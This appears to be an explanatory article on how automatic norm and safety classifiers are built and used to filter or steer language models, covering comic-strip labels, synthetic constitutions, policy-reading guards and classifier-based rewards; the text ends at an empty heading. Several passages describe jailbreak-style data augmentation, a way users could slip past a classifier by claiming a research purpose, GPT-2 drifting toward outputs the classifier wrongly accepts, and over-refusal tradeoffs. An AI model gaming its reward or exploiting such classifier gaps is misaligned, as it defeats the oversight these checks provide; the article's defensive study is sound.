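# Automatic norm classifiers and the control of language model content

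## What is a norm classifier, and why leave people out of the labelling?

A norm classifier is a machine learning model that takes a text and outputs a verdict on whether it breaks a rule about acceptable content. Social media companies use these classifiers to find posts that violate their terms. Companies that build language models, the systems that write the replies in products such as ChatGPT, use a classifier's verdicts during training to make a model less likely to write certain things. Once the model is in use, they can also use a classifier to check users' messages and the model's replies. A classifier used this way is called a guard, and it often evaluates a message and its reply together.

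Norm classifiers have mostly learned from examples that people labelled one at a time. Developers now often use labels from other models instead, and nobody has established how reliably these classifiers can control what language models write across many kinds of content.

### Conventions and policies

A content norm is a rule about what a text may or may not contain. Some are social conventions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to steer a language model with a norm classifier in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*. They treat norms as informal, unwritten rules, and people who break them face punishment or exclusion. One of the norm-breaking sentences in their study describes a man who considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy, which no law forbids but most readers would recognize as wrong.

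Other content norms are written policies, which their writers can tailor to the product. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of two classifier models, gives the example of a video game forum that wants to pick out posts about cheating in the game, though a rival forum could welcome such posts.

People who dispute a verdict under a written policy can check the text, even if it is vague, but a convention has no text, so the only authority is the people who share it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier first learned from a children's comic strip that taught mainstream American ideas of good behaviour, and that it reflects those ideas as a result.

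A content norm need not concern harm. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Zefr, tested models on "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from content that the advertiser wants to avoid. One of the three categories was children's videos. An alcohol brand does not want to advertise next to a children's video, and sometimes the law forbids it, so the video counts as a violation for that advertiser even though there is nothing wrong with it.

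### From a text to a decision

A classifier's input may be a single sentence, an exchange, or a social media post with its pictures. The simplest output is a yes or no. For example, the classifier that Peng and colleagues used read one sentence and output 0 for norm-breaking or 1 for acceptable. Other classifiers output a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of a violation. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as a violation. A post that scores 0.6 is removed if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable texts. The right threshold depends on which mistake the operator considers worse, and training cannot determine that.

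To count the mistakes, a developer needs texts that already carry the right verdict. The verdict attached to a text is its label. Labels do two separate jobs: the developer uses some to train the classifier and holds others back to test it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, of which 100 violate the norm according to their labels. Comparing the labels with the classifier's verdicts gives four possible outcomes, here with invented numbers:

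| | Violations | Acceptable texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (caught) | 45 (wrongly flagged) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (missed) | 855 (rightly passed) | 875 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that are violations, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of violations that it misses, 20 of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, 80 of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags in this example are wrong, even with a false positive rate of only 5%, because acceptable texts outnumber violations nine to one.

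F1 folds two of these concerns into a single score from 0 to 100. It combines precision with the share of violations caught, which researchers call recall and which is 80% here:

F1 = 2 × 64 × 80 / (64 + 80) ≈ 71

This kind of average stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. If it flagged every text, it would catch all the violations, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 about 18. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a weaker test. It is 93.5% in the table, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

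Real systems trade these quantities off differently. In tests by Levi and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the risky videos with a precision of 84%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 83% with a precision of 94%. Gemini had the higher F1 score, 91 to 87, but an operator especially concerned about wrongful flags might well prefer GPT-4o.

Base rates vary even more, and they depend on how the content was collected. In the Zefr dataset, 823 of the 1,500 videos (55%) were risky. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a hand count in which 2.7% of a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky were unsafe. A precision figure measured on the videos would not hold for a classifier run at scale on a feed like Bluesky's.

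### The usual route

Traditionally, a company writes a policy, people apply it to thousands of examples, and a developer trains a classifier on the resulting labels. As OpenAI points out, the classifier never receives the policy itself. It receives only texts labelled safe or unsafe, and has to infer the boundary from their similarities and differences. Suppose the game forum's examples include no posts that complain about cheaters. The classifier may then learn to treat the word "cheat" itself as the offence, and nothing in its training would correct the mistake.

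*CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, describes how large platforms moderate content. Policy teams can use discretion in edge cases, but they are slow and reach only a tiny fraction of decisions. Nearly all the rest fall to frontline reviewers, who are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and to models trained to predict what those reviewers would decide. Companies therefore write frontline policies as black-and-white codes, so that different reviewers reach the same verdict and the models have consistent verdicts to learn from. A norm thus starts as an intention, is written down as a code, and reaches the classifier as a set of individual verdicts. If the reviewers consistently misread the code in the same way, the classifier learns the misreading as though it were the policy.

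Even so, the method works well. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read the policy directly. Traditional classifiers are also quick and cheap to run. So the main reason for leaving people out has to be something other than accuracy.

### Reasons for leaving people out

The most obvious reason to leave people out is the volume of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted about 2.6 billion messages a day from users on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. The service had some 700 million weekly users that July, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion. At ten seconds a message, reading one day of the June 2025 messages would take more than 900,000 people eight hours each, without the model's replies.

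The argument from volume shows only that people cannot review all the live traffic. People can produce the thousands or tens of thousands of labels needed to train a classifier. The argument applies to training labels only when a developer wants to cover many norms in many languages and each needs its own labelled set.

Levi and colleagues put the cost of professional review for their 1,500 videos at $974, or about 65 cents a video, against $25 to $459 for the six models they tried. The reviewers scored higher, with an F1 of 98 against 86 to 91 for the models. The comparison somewhat favours the reviewers, since the models had to match labels that came out of the same review process, and much stronger models have appeared since. The most expensive model to run, Meta's Llama 3.2, scored lowest.

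Careful labelling also multiplies the cost, because each text usually needs more than one opinion. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a large dataset of social media posts about US elections, aimed to have five people judge each post, but labour costs limited this to 1,000 posts, about 1% of the dataset.

They needed five opinions because annotators disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves. *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes a moderation system built on a library of past cases, shows how much work it takes to get consistent labels. Twenty senior moderators label the initial cases over five rounds. In each round, a random tenth of the labels goes through double-blind review. If agreement is 95% or lower, the moderators revise the labels in question and submit them for review again.

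A model that applies one set of instructions to every text avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* lists more consistent labels among the benefits. Consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, all six models in the Zefr study wrongly put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the category of drugs, alcohol and tobacco. When the norm is a social convention, annotators may disagree because people in that society disagree, and a single model's labels would not show this.

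For a developer, policy changes are perhaps the strongest reason to leave people out of the labelling. When a company revises a policy, some of its existing labels become wrong, and finding them takes work. The moderators in *Case as Judge* search the library for cases that the change might affect, inspect them and correct the labels by hand. A traditional classifier also needs retraining. OpenAI said that having GPT-4 read the policy directly cut the cycle from months to hours. For a company that has just discovered a new kind of abuse, that speed could matter more than several points of F1.

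Finally, labelling can strain the people who read the texts. Levi and colleagues cite research showing that disturbing material harms moderators' well-being, and OpenAI also gives relief from this burden as a reason to use GPT-4. Smaller labelling jobs reduce the harm but don't remove it, because somebody still has to read even a test set of a few hundred texts about child abuse or torture.

### Three meanings of "without human annotation"

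These reasons apply to different stages of building and using a classifier, and so does the phrase "without human annotation". It can mean that no person labelled the training examples, that no person labelled the test examples, or that no person reviews the classifier's decisions once it is running. A system can fit one of these descriptions but not the other two.

A machine-made training label is one that no person assigned to the individual example. A model may assign it by applying a constitution, which is a written set of rules about which content is allowed, or it may follow from the source of the text. Peng and colleagues' classifier was trained on the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, in which one character always misbehaves and the other always behaves well, so each label follows from the character. These labels still depend on human judgement, because the strip's writer decided how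 each character behaves. gpt-oss-safeguard also depends indirectly on human judgement. A developer can give it a new policy without any labelled examples, but OpenAI first developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts.

**Testing.** If a model also labels the test examples, the classifier's score measures its agreement with that model, and any mistake they share counts as correct. Many projects that limit human labelling elsewhere therefore still use it for testing. Peng and colleagues hired 70 crowd workers to judge the sentences their language model generated. Each sentence received at least three labels, and the majority decided the result. In the Bluesky study, two coauthors labelled every post by hand.

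To protect users' privacy, Chatterji and colleagues had a language model sort about a million ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose, and no person saw any of them. They validated the sorting on public conversations instead. This is a real check, but it would miss errors that arise only because private messages differ from public ones. A difference between the texts a classifier was tested on and the texts it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

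Platforms already make a large share of their live moderation decisions without people. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the reasons that online platforms must give under EU law when they restrict content. It counts about 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. That percentage covers only how the final decision was made, and the classifiers involved may well have learned from human labels.

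Removing people from live review has also started public arguments. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the AI systems replacing human moderators miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta says the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests. Both could be true, since accuracy can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. To find out, Meta would need reliable labels for posts in those languages, but it has been cutting the staff who could provide them.

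## Where do labels come from if no person assigns them?

Developers have three main ways to get labels without asking anyone about individual texts. They can find text that somebody has already sorted into good and bad, have a model write examples on request, or give a model the written policy and have it judge each text. All three still depend on judgements people made earlier, when they wrote a story, a constitution or a policy.

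### Text that comes already sorted

The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Its sentences come already labelled, because one boy, Goofus, always misbehaves and the other, Gallant, never does.

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used this to build the classifier that Peng and colleagues later applied to GPT-2. They took the text of strips published between 1995 and 2017, which came to 1,387 sentences, and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. Without that step, a classifier could have reached a perfect score by detecting the word "Goofus".

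The researchers trained their models on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. Their best model, BERT, a language model from 2018, matched the strip's labels on 90.8% of the test sentences, compared with 61.4% without training on the strip. Twenty people who judged sentences from the strip matched its labels 81.8% of the time. BERT had trained on nearly 700 examples of what counts as bad behaviour in this strip, while the people had to rely on their own ideas, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understands manners better than adults do.

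To see whether the classifier worked beyond the strip, Frazier and colleagues also tested it on *Plotto*, a 1920s book of plot ideas for fiction writers, and on a set of plot summaries from science fiction fan sites. Neither collection came with labels, so five crowd workers judged each sentence, and the researchers dropped the sentences they disagreed on. The table shows accuracy for BERT and for XLNet, a similar model. The last row gives the approximate accuracy of assigning every sentence the more common label, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

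| | Comic strip | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained only on the strip | 90.8% | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained only on the strip | 84.6% | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, with further training on crowd labels | not applicable | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Always choosing the more common label | 51% | 74% | 63% |

Frazier and colleagues see good transfer in these results, but the last row makes the transfer look weaker. On *Plotto*, BERT was no more accurate than a rule that ignores the text, although its labels had a correlation of 0.34 with the crowd's, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The large improvements came only when people supplied labels for the new material. Which of the two models did better also depended on the collection, so a developer without any human labels could not have known which one to use.

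Peng and colleagues then found that the classifier did not transfer well to ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life, and gathered new human labels for the stories. This is a little surprising, because the comic strip is also about everyday life. One likely reason is that every panel of the strip teaches a lesson, so it has no neutral behaviour, whereas many sentences in ROCStories describe things like going for a jog.

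The labels reflect the norms of a particular time as well as those of American society. Frazier and colleagues chose recent strips because conventions had changed so much since the 1940s, and that choice determined which decades' norms the classifier would learn. Similarly, they cut the plot ideas from *Plotto* from 1,462 to 900 because some were openly racist or misogynistic. The classifier also classifies each sentence alone, so if a sentence says that a boy takes a bicycle, it can't determine whether the bicycle is his.

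Labels of this kind are also coarse, because the strip doesn't specify which social principle each panel upholds or violates. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) wanted to record this in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. They first asked three crowd workers per panel to choose from a list of 27 values. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose. The prompt included a human-written description of the scene and stated whether the behaviour followed or violated social norms, which the researchers knew from the character. They asked the model five times for each panel, kept the most frequent answer and had people review the choices.

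The more serious limit is that few norms have a source of labeled examples like *Goofus & Gallant*. *Highlights* publishes one strip a month, and no comparable series shows right and wrong ways to discuss cheating on a video game forum.

### Writing examples to order

If no labeled text exists, a developer can have a model write some. The developer tells the model to write a message that breaks or follows a certain rule, then stores the message with the matching label. Nobody needs to judge the text, because the instruction already determines its label.

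The best-known system of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, particularly in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The labels begin with a constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The published constitution on chemical weapons has a short list of harmful topics, such as acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its list of harmless topics is much longer and includes school chemistry, cleaning products and making a sandwich.

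The texts labeled harmless also include ones about phishing scams, counterfeit money and planning an assassination. Anthropic doesn't consider these acceptable, but a classifier for chemical weapons isn't supposed to catch them. Each label means only that a text keeps or breaks one particular norm, so a developer who reused the data to train a general safety classifier would teach it to treat scams and assassination plans as harmless.

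Next, a model writes queries across all of these categories. Ordinary models would refuse many of the harmful ones, so Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The same model then writes both harmful and harmless replies to each query, and another model removes any refusals.

The researchers then create more examples through augmentation. They translate and paraphrase the originals, vary the surrounding instructions, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. Each new version keeps the label of the original because the researchers assume its meaning has not changed. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks around the forbidden queries, some spread over several turns. In their tests, more data and more kinds of augmentation generally improved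 the classifiers.

Finally, they train two classifiers, both of which start out as language models. One reads the user's input and predicts the verdict as if it were the next word. The other reads the model's reply while the model is still writing it, and has to produce a score after every token, meaning a word or part of a word. This raises a labelling problem, because the label applies to the whole reply and says nothing about its first ten words. Sharma and colleagues solve it by giving every partial reply the label of the complete one. For a reply of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimizes

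L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the classifier's score after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, which preserves the model's language ability, and λ is the weight on L_NTP.

Many of these partial labels are wrong if taken literally, since a harmful reply can open with an innocent sentence. The classifier can still learn to predict from the opening whether the reply will become harmful. At the start of training, p_t is the current score. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replace it with the highest score so far in the reply. This is closer to real use, where a system that has cut off a reply cannot undo that decision.

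People wrote and revised the constitution. An early version of the system refused too many harmless requests, and one of the remedies was to make the harmless side of the constitution much longer. To reduce wrongful flags further, Anthropic trains the classifiers on a fixed set of benign queries from an outside contractor. It did not use its customers' conversations for this. Every query in the set is labeled harmless because Anthropic ordered harmless queries.

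### A twin for every violation

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to a much wider range of content. Astroware AI released this guard with public weights in July 2026. It checks only users' prompts and leaves the model's replies to other tools.

Its constitution has 46 policies: 29 describe harmful content, including chemical weapons, animal cruelty, defamation and copyright infringement, and 17 describe harmless content, such as programming questions and creative writing. The developers divide the policies into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories because a model given a broad instruction, such as to write requests about violence, tends to produce variations on a few obvious ideas. Narrow subcategories lead it to write less obvious requests. For each subcategory, the developers also vary the form of the request, for example from a direct question to a role-play.

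The resulting dataset has 1,259,451 records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but deliberately close to a violation, and 17% are more general harmless requests. The harmless records train the classifier not to flag acceptable content.

Many of the near misses are benign twins. Every harmful subcategory has a twin that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, the subcategories on arson list terms such as "accelerant" that fire investigators also use, so the twin can be a question about how investigators detect accelerants. The legitimate purpose comes from a list of nine purposes, including law, history, journalism and forensics. If any twin is missing, the software that builds the dataset reports an error.

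The video game forum shows why twins help. If it bans requests for aimbots, which are programs that aim for the player, a violation might read "Which aimbot gets past the anti-cheat system?" Its twin could be "How does the anti-cheat system spot an aimbot?" The two posts share most of their important words, but only the first is a request for help with cheating.

Now suppose that the training data has 1,000 violations, 900 of which contain the word "aimbot", and 1,000 acceptable posts about maps and high scores, only 10 of which contain it. A rule that flags every post with the word "aimbot" is right about 900 violations and 990 acceptable posts, an accuracy of 94.5%. A classifier can do very well in training with this rule alone, so training does little to push it toward a subtler one. If twins replace the acceptable posts, and 900 of them also contain the word, the same rule is right about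 900 violations but only 100 acceptable posts. Its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance. To do better, the classifier has to rely on whatever still separates the two groups, which is mostly what the writer wants to do.

Twins can also introduce shortcuts. If every acceptable text about arson mentions a historian or a court case, the classifier may learn that these words make a request safe, and users could get past it by claiming to be writing a history essay. Astroware's developers try to prevent this by adding the same disguises to both acceptable and unacceptable texts, including role-play, claims of a research purpose and text in code. People also have many innocent reasons to ask about dangerous things beyond the list of nine legitimate purposes, and the classifier may do worse on those.

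The developers found a similar shortcut in their multilingual data. At first they translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. They now translate both members of each pair, which has reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

Human writing and choices enter this pipeline at several points. Models tend to write unnaturally tidy prompts, so the generator imitates the length and tone of real prompts and prompts from existing safety datasets. The developers use these prompts as style references and difficult examples, but say they never use the older datasets to decide where the boundary lies. They also add handcrafted records to fix specific weaknesses that the constitution's categories don't cover.

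### When the text does not match the instruction

A label made this way records what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the model wrote. Suppose the model is told to write a harmless question about the history of locks, but misreads the instruction and asks how to break into a neighbour's house. The record is still labelled "harmless", and a classifier trained on many such records will learn to let burglary questions through. The opposite error happens when a model told to write a violation writes something mild or refuses. The classifier then learns to treat mild requests or polite refusals as violations.

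One such case in *HaloGuard 1.0* began with a request to translate harmful content into Swahili. The translating model refused in Swahili, so a filter that searched for English refusal phrases missed the refusal, and it entered the data labelled as harmless. The developers now compare the meaning of each translation with 16 typical refusals. Real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for similarity and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates the two.

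Translations can also fail in a less obvious way, by softening a harmful request that keeps its harmful label. The developers therefore have another model check whether each harmful request has kept its intent. In a small trial in Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that were accurate according to the refusal filter and a manual review. The developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. That was reasonable given how many accurate translations it rejected, but the remaining filters look only for refusals and for garbled, repetitive text. As a result, the labels are checked least in some of the languages that models handle worst.

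Sharma and colleagues found the same kinds of error. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, and queries meant to be benign can come too close to the boundary. For jailbreaks, they recommend testing each generated attack on a helpful-only model. If it doesn't produce a harmful reply, it isn't a good example of an attack, even if it was generated from an instruction to write one.

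Scattered mistakes probably do limited damage in a dataset of a million records. It is worse if the generator misapplies a rule, because the error will appear in every example it writes for that rule. Astroware's developers keep a log of the records that their checks reject or rewrite. If examples meant to be harmless keep turning into usable instructions for harm under one policy, deleting them one at a time would only hide the cause. The developers take this pattern as a sign that the policy or the prompt needs rewriting.

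### Reading the policy

A model can also assign labels: it takes in the policy and the text, then classifies whether the text breaks the policy. Usually a separate model does this, though a model can also label its own conversations.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, works in this way. It takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer's own categories, definitions and thresholds guide the classification. The game forum's policy could ban requests for cheating software but welcome questions about how the game detects it. The model should then match the first aimbot post to the ban and the second to the exception, even if it has never seen an example from the forum.

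It can do this because it was trained on other policies. OpenAI developed the approach, reinforcement learning with rewards for agreeing with human experts, in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company has published few other details, but *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable method step by step.

Li and colleagues collected existing safety datasets with 19 sets of rules and 167 policies in all. Some of these go beyond the usual concerns about violence or drugs, such as the human resources policies of technology companies. Each training prompt contains a text and a changing selection of policies, so the model has to read the policies and can't memorize a fixed list. To begin training, they showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct answers to a small set of examples, had it write explanations, and trained the model on 1,383 of these explanations.

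After that, the model writes several answers for each text, and each answer earns a reward:

R = F × (a·S + b·C), where a + b = 1

S is 1 if the safe or unsafe verdict matches the dataset's label and 0 if it doesn't. C is 1 if the answer names the right policy. F is 1 if the answer is in the required format, 0.5 if it has extra text after the reasoning, and 0 if the format is wrong. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The training method subtracts their average, 0.625, from each reward, which leaves +0.375, +0.375, −0.125 and −0.625. It then makes the answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

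The correct answers in this procedure are labels that other projects had already collected, many from human annotators. The model's ability to apply a new policy therefore depends on thousands of earlier judgments about other policies. If those annotators tended to treat rude jokes as harassment, the model may do the same under a policy that permits them.

A correct verdict also receives the same reward whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. OpenAI didn't train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning directly either, because it wants the reasoning to remain a useful record of how the model reached its verdict. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the drawback is that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. A moderator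 who reads it may therefore find a rule that isn't in the policy.

Most of the human judgement now goes into wording the policy, and developers can borrow even that wording. OpenAI has published policies for teenagers' safety, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, that developers can give directly to the model. This saves work, but one company's view of what is suitable for a 15-year-old may end up in many unrelated products.

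### Cost, speed and typical errors

| | Text already sorted | Written to order | Reading the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing the labels | Very low, if such text exists | Model time to write and check examples | None for a new policy, once the reader exists |
| Cost of each verdict in use | Low | Low | High |
| What a policy change requires | A different source of text | New examples and retraining | New wording |
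| Typical error | Applies the source's norms where they don't fit | Learns from texts that don't match their labels | Misreads the policy or adds to it |

Training a classifier costs little money once the data exists. Astroware trained the smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, in 8 hours on two H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres. The version with 4 billion parameters took 31 hours. Writing, translating and checking well over a million records probably cost a good deal more, but Astroware gives no figure.

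A model that reads the policy uses most of its resources later, when it classifies content. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of the two models, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, about six times as many as the small HaloGuard has in total. It also has to write out its reasoning before each verdict. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches. To keep this down, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and sends the reasoning model only the content they flag.

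In return, a policy change takes effect as soon as someone edits the text. When OpenAI launches a new model, it starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The developer still needs some examples with trustworthy labels to check that the new wording works as intended. Changing a constitution takes longer, because the developer has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier. For HaloGuard, a new harmful policy also needs its own subcategories and twins, with translations into dozens of languages. With the comic strip, a developer can't change the policy at all, because Goofus's behavior in the existing strips is fixed.

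A model that reads the policy is probably the better choice for a rule that changes every week, or for a forum with a few thousand posts a day. The small classifier soon saves more money than its training data cost if the rule is stable and there are hundreds of millions of messages to check.

Developers can also combine these methods, for example by having a reading model label a large set of texts once and then training a small classifier on them. Astroware already uses one model to check examples that another has written. The checking model compares each record with the constitution and rewrites those that have drifted from it. This should catch examples where the generator didn't follow its instructions, but it is much less likely to catch a rule that both models misinterpret in the same way.

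## How does a classifier steer a model during training, and what happens to its mistakes?

Developers can use a classifier to steer a model's training in two ways. They can use it to choose or mark the text the model learns from, or they can have it score the model's own output and train the model to score higher. The second method gives the classifier more influence, but it can also reward the model for text that the classifier scores too highly by mistake.

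### Rewards and punishments for GPT-2

Peng and colleagues used the second method on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 learned to write from internet text, so it also learned to describe people behaving badly. The researchers had it write sentences, ran their norm classifier on them, and turned each classification into a reward or a penalty.

The training method is a policy gradient, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and punished ones less likely. In its basic form, the loss for a sentence of n words is

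L = −R × (1/n) × Σ log p(w_i), summed over i = 1 to n

Here p(w_i) is the probability the model assigned to word i given the words before it. R is the reward, for example +1 for an acceptable sentence and −1 for a norm-breaking one. Training adjusts the model to reduce L.

Suppose GPT-2 writes "He shoved his sister" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The average of their logarithms is −1.38. The classifier flags the sentence, so R is −1 and L is also −1.38. Training reduces L by lowering the probabilities, which makes the sentence less likely. If R were +1, L would be 1.38, and training would raise the probabilities instead.

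The penalty applies to all four words, although only "shoved" caused it. This matters less over thousands of sentences, because "he" and "his" also appear in many acceptable ones.

This example holds only if the target words are the ones GPT-2 wrote. Peng and colleagues call the target word the "ground truth", which normally means the next word in a human-written text, even though GPT-2 wrote the sentence. Using human-written words as targets could reverse the effect. If the original story continued with "He hugged his sister", the punishment for shoving would make "hugged" less likely. The method did reduce norm-breaking text, so the targets were probably GPT-2's own words, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

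The researchers tested the method on three collections of stories and on toxicity data. According to crowd workers, norm-breaking text fell by 27% to 61%, depending on the dataset, though the test sets were small. The result for ROCStories, one of the story collections, provides little evidence about control without human labels, because the classifier needed new human labels for that collection.

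The classifier also measured a larger improvement than the crowd workers did. For science fiction, the classifier measured a fall of 55%, while the workers found a fall of 31%. For a model trained on a balanced toxicity dataset, the classifier measured about 35% and the workers 13%.

A classifier whose error rates stayed constant would understate the improvement. Suppose it catches 85% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of acceptable sentences, and training cuts violations from 40% of sentences to 20%. The share of flagged sentences then drops from 43% to 29%. That is a fall of about a third, although violations fell by half, because the classifier still flags some acceptable sentences. If a classifier overstates the improvement, its error rates have probably changed during training. This likely happened because GPT-2 moved towards norm-breaking sentences that the classifier accepts, although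 with such small test sets chance may explain part of the overstatement.

The classifier was 81% to 90% accurate when compared with human judgements, so good overall accuracy didn't prevent this.

### Using a model's judgement as the reward

Later systems took their rewards from language models given written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this approach to train an assistant without human labels for harmfulness.

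The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model wrote a reply, criticised it using a principle from the constitution, and rewrote it. It could repeat the criticism and rewriting several times with different principles. They then trained a model on the rewritten replies.

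The reward came in a second stage. The new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a separate feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for each question. They used the feedback model's probabilities as labels, so a 70% preference for the first reply was recorded as 70% rather than as a clear win. They collected 182,831 of these comparisons and added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then trained a preference model on this mixture to give any reply a single score, which they used as the reward.

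Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than earlier ones trained on human labels. It was also almost never evasive. Some of its advantage probably came from a change in instructions. The workers who compared the assistants had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the workers who produced the older labels had often rewarded evasiveness, so the older assistants had learned to be evasive.

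Principles such as "choose the less harmful response" also leave the feedback model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tried to reduce this discretion at OpenAI. They split a detailed policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability that each one was true. They combined the answers with an ordinary score for helpfulness:

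total reward = helpfulness score + Σ w_i × φ_i

Each φ_i is usually the probability that one statement about the reply is true, and w_i is that statement's weight. In an example with invented numbers, the model receives a request it should refuse. A reply that complies has a helpfulness score of 3, and a polite refusal has a score of 1. The weight is +2 for refusing and −2 for complying. If the grading model gives the first reply a 2% chance of being a refusal and a 97% chance of complying, its total is 3 + 0.04 − 1.94 = 1.10. If it gives the second reply 99% and 1%, the total is 1 + 1.98 − 0.02 = 2.96, so the refusal now has a higher total than the reply that complies.

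Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on about 6,700 prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote four replies as instructed, for instance a perfect refusal, two bad refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. The instructions determined how the replies ranked, so nobody had to rank them by hand. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the questions for the grading model.

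They compared three versions of a large model. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one acceptable request in seven. Training with rules nearly eliminated these refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. The difference in safety looks larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 2, a guard from Meta, classified 1.2% of the replies as unsafe for the model trained on human labels and 4.8% for the one trained with rules. The rules look like the better choice for a norm against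 rude jokes, but for a norm against bomb-making instructions, a fourfold difference in violations may well matter more than the extra refusals.

The quality of the grading model also mattered. Average accuracy on the statements ranged from 44% to 94% across four sizes of grader. When the researchers trained a model with weaker graders, its safety stayed about the same, but it learned the graders' mistakes and refused more acceptable requests. Current models are much stronger than the ones in this experiment, so simple questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, are unlikely to be the main source of grading mistakes now.

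In 2026, developers still train models to follow written principles, often together with data filtering. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers first ran automated filters over the pretraining data to remove sexual content and sensitive personal information. They later trained a separate safety model with examples and rewards aimed at the principles it should follow. They then combined it with a second model, trained for general ability, through distillation, in which a student model learns from its teachers' outputs or scores.

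### Filtering what the model reads

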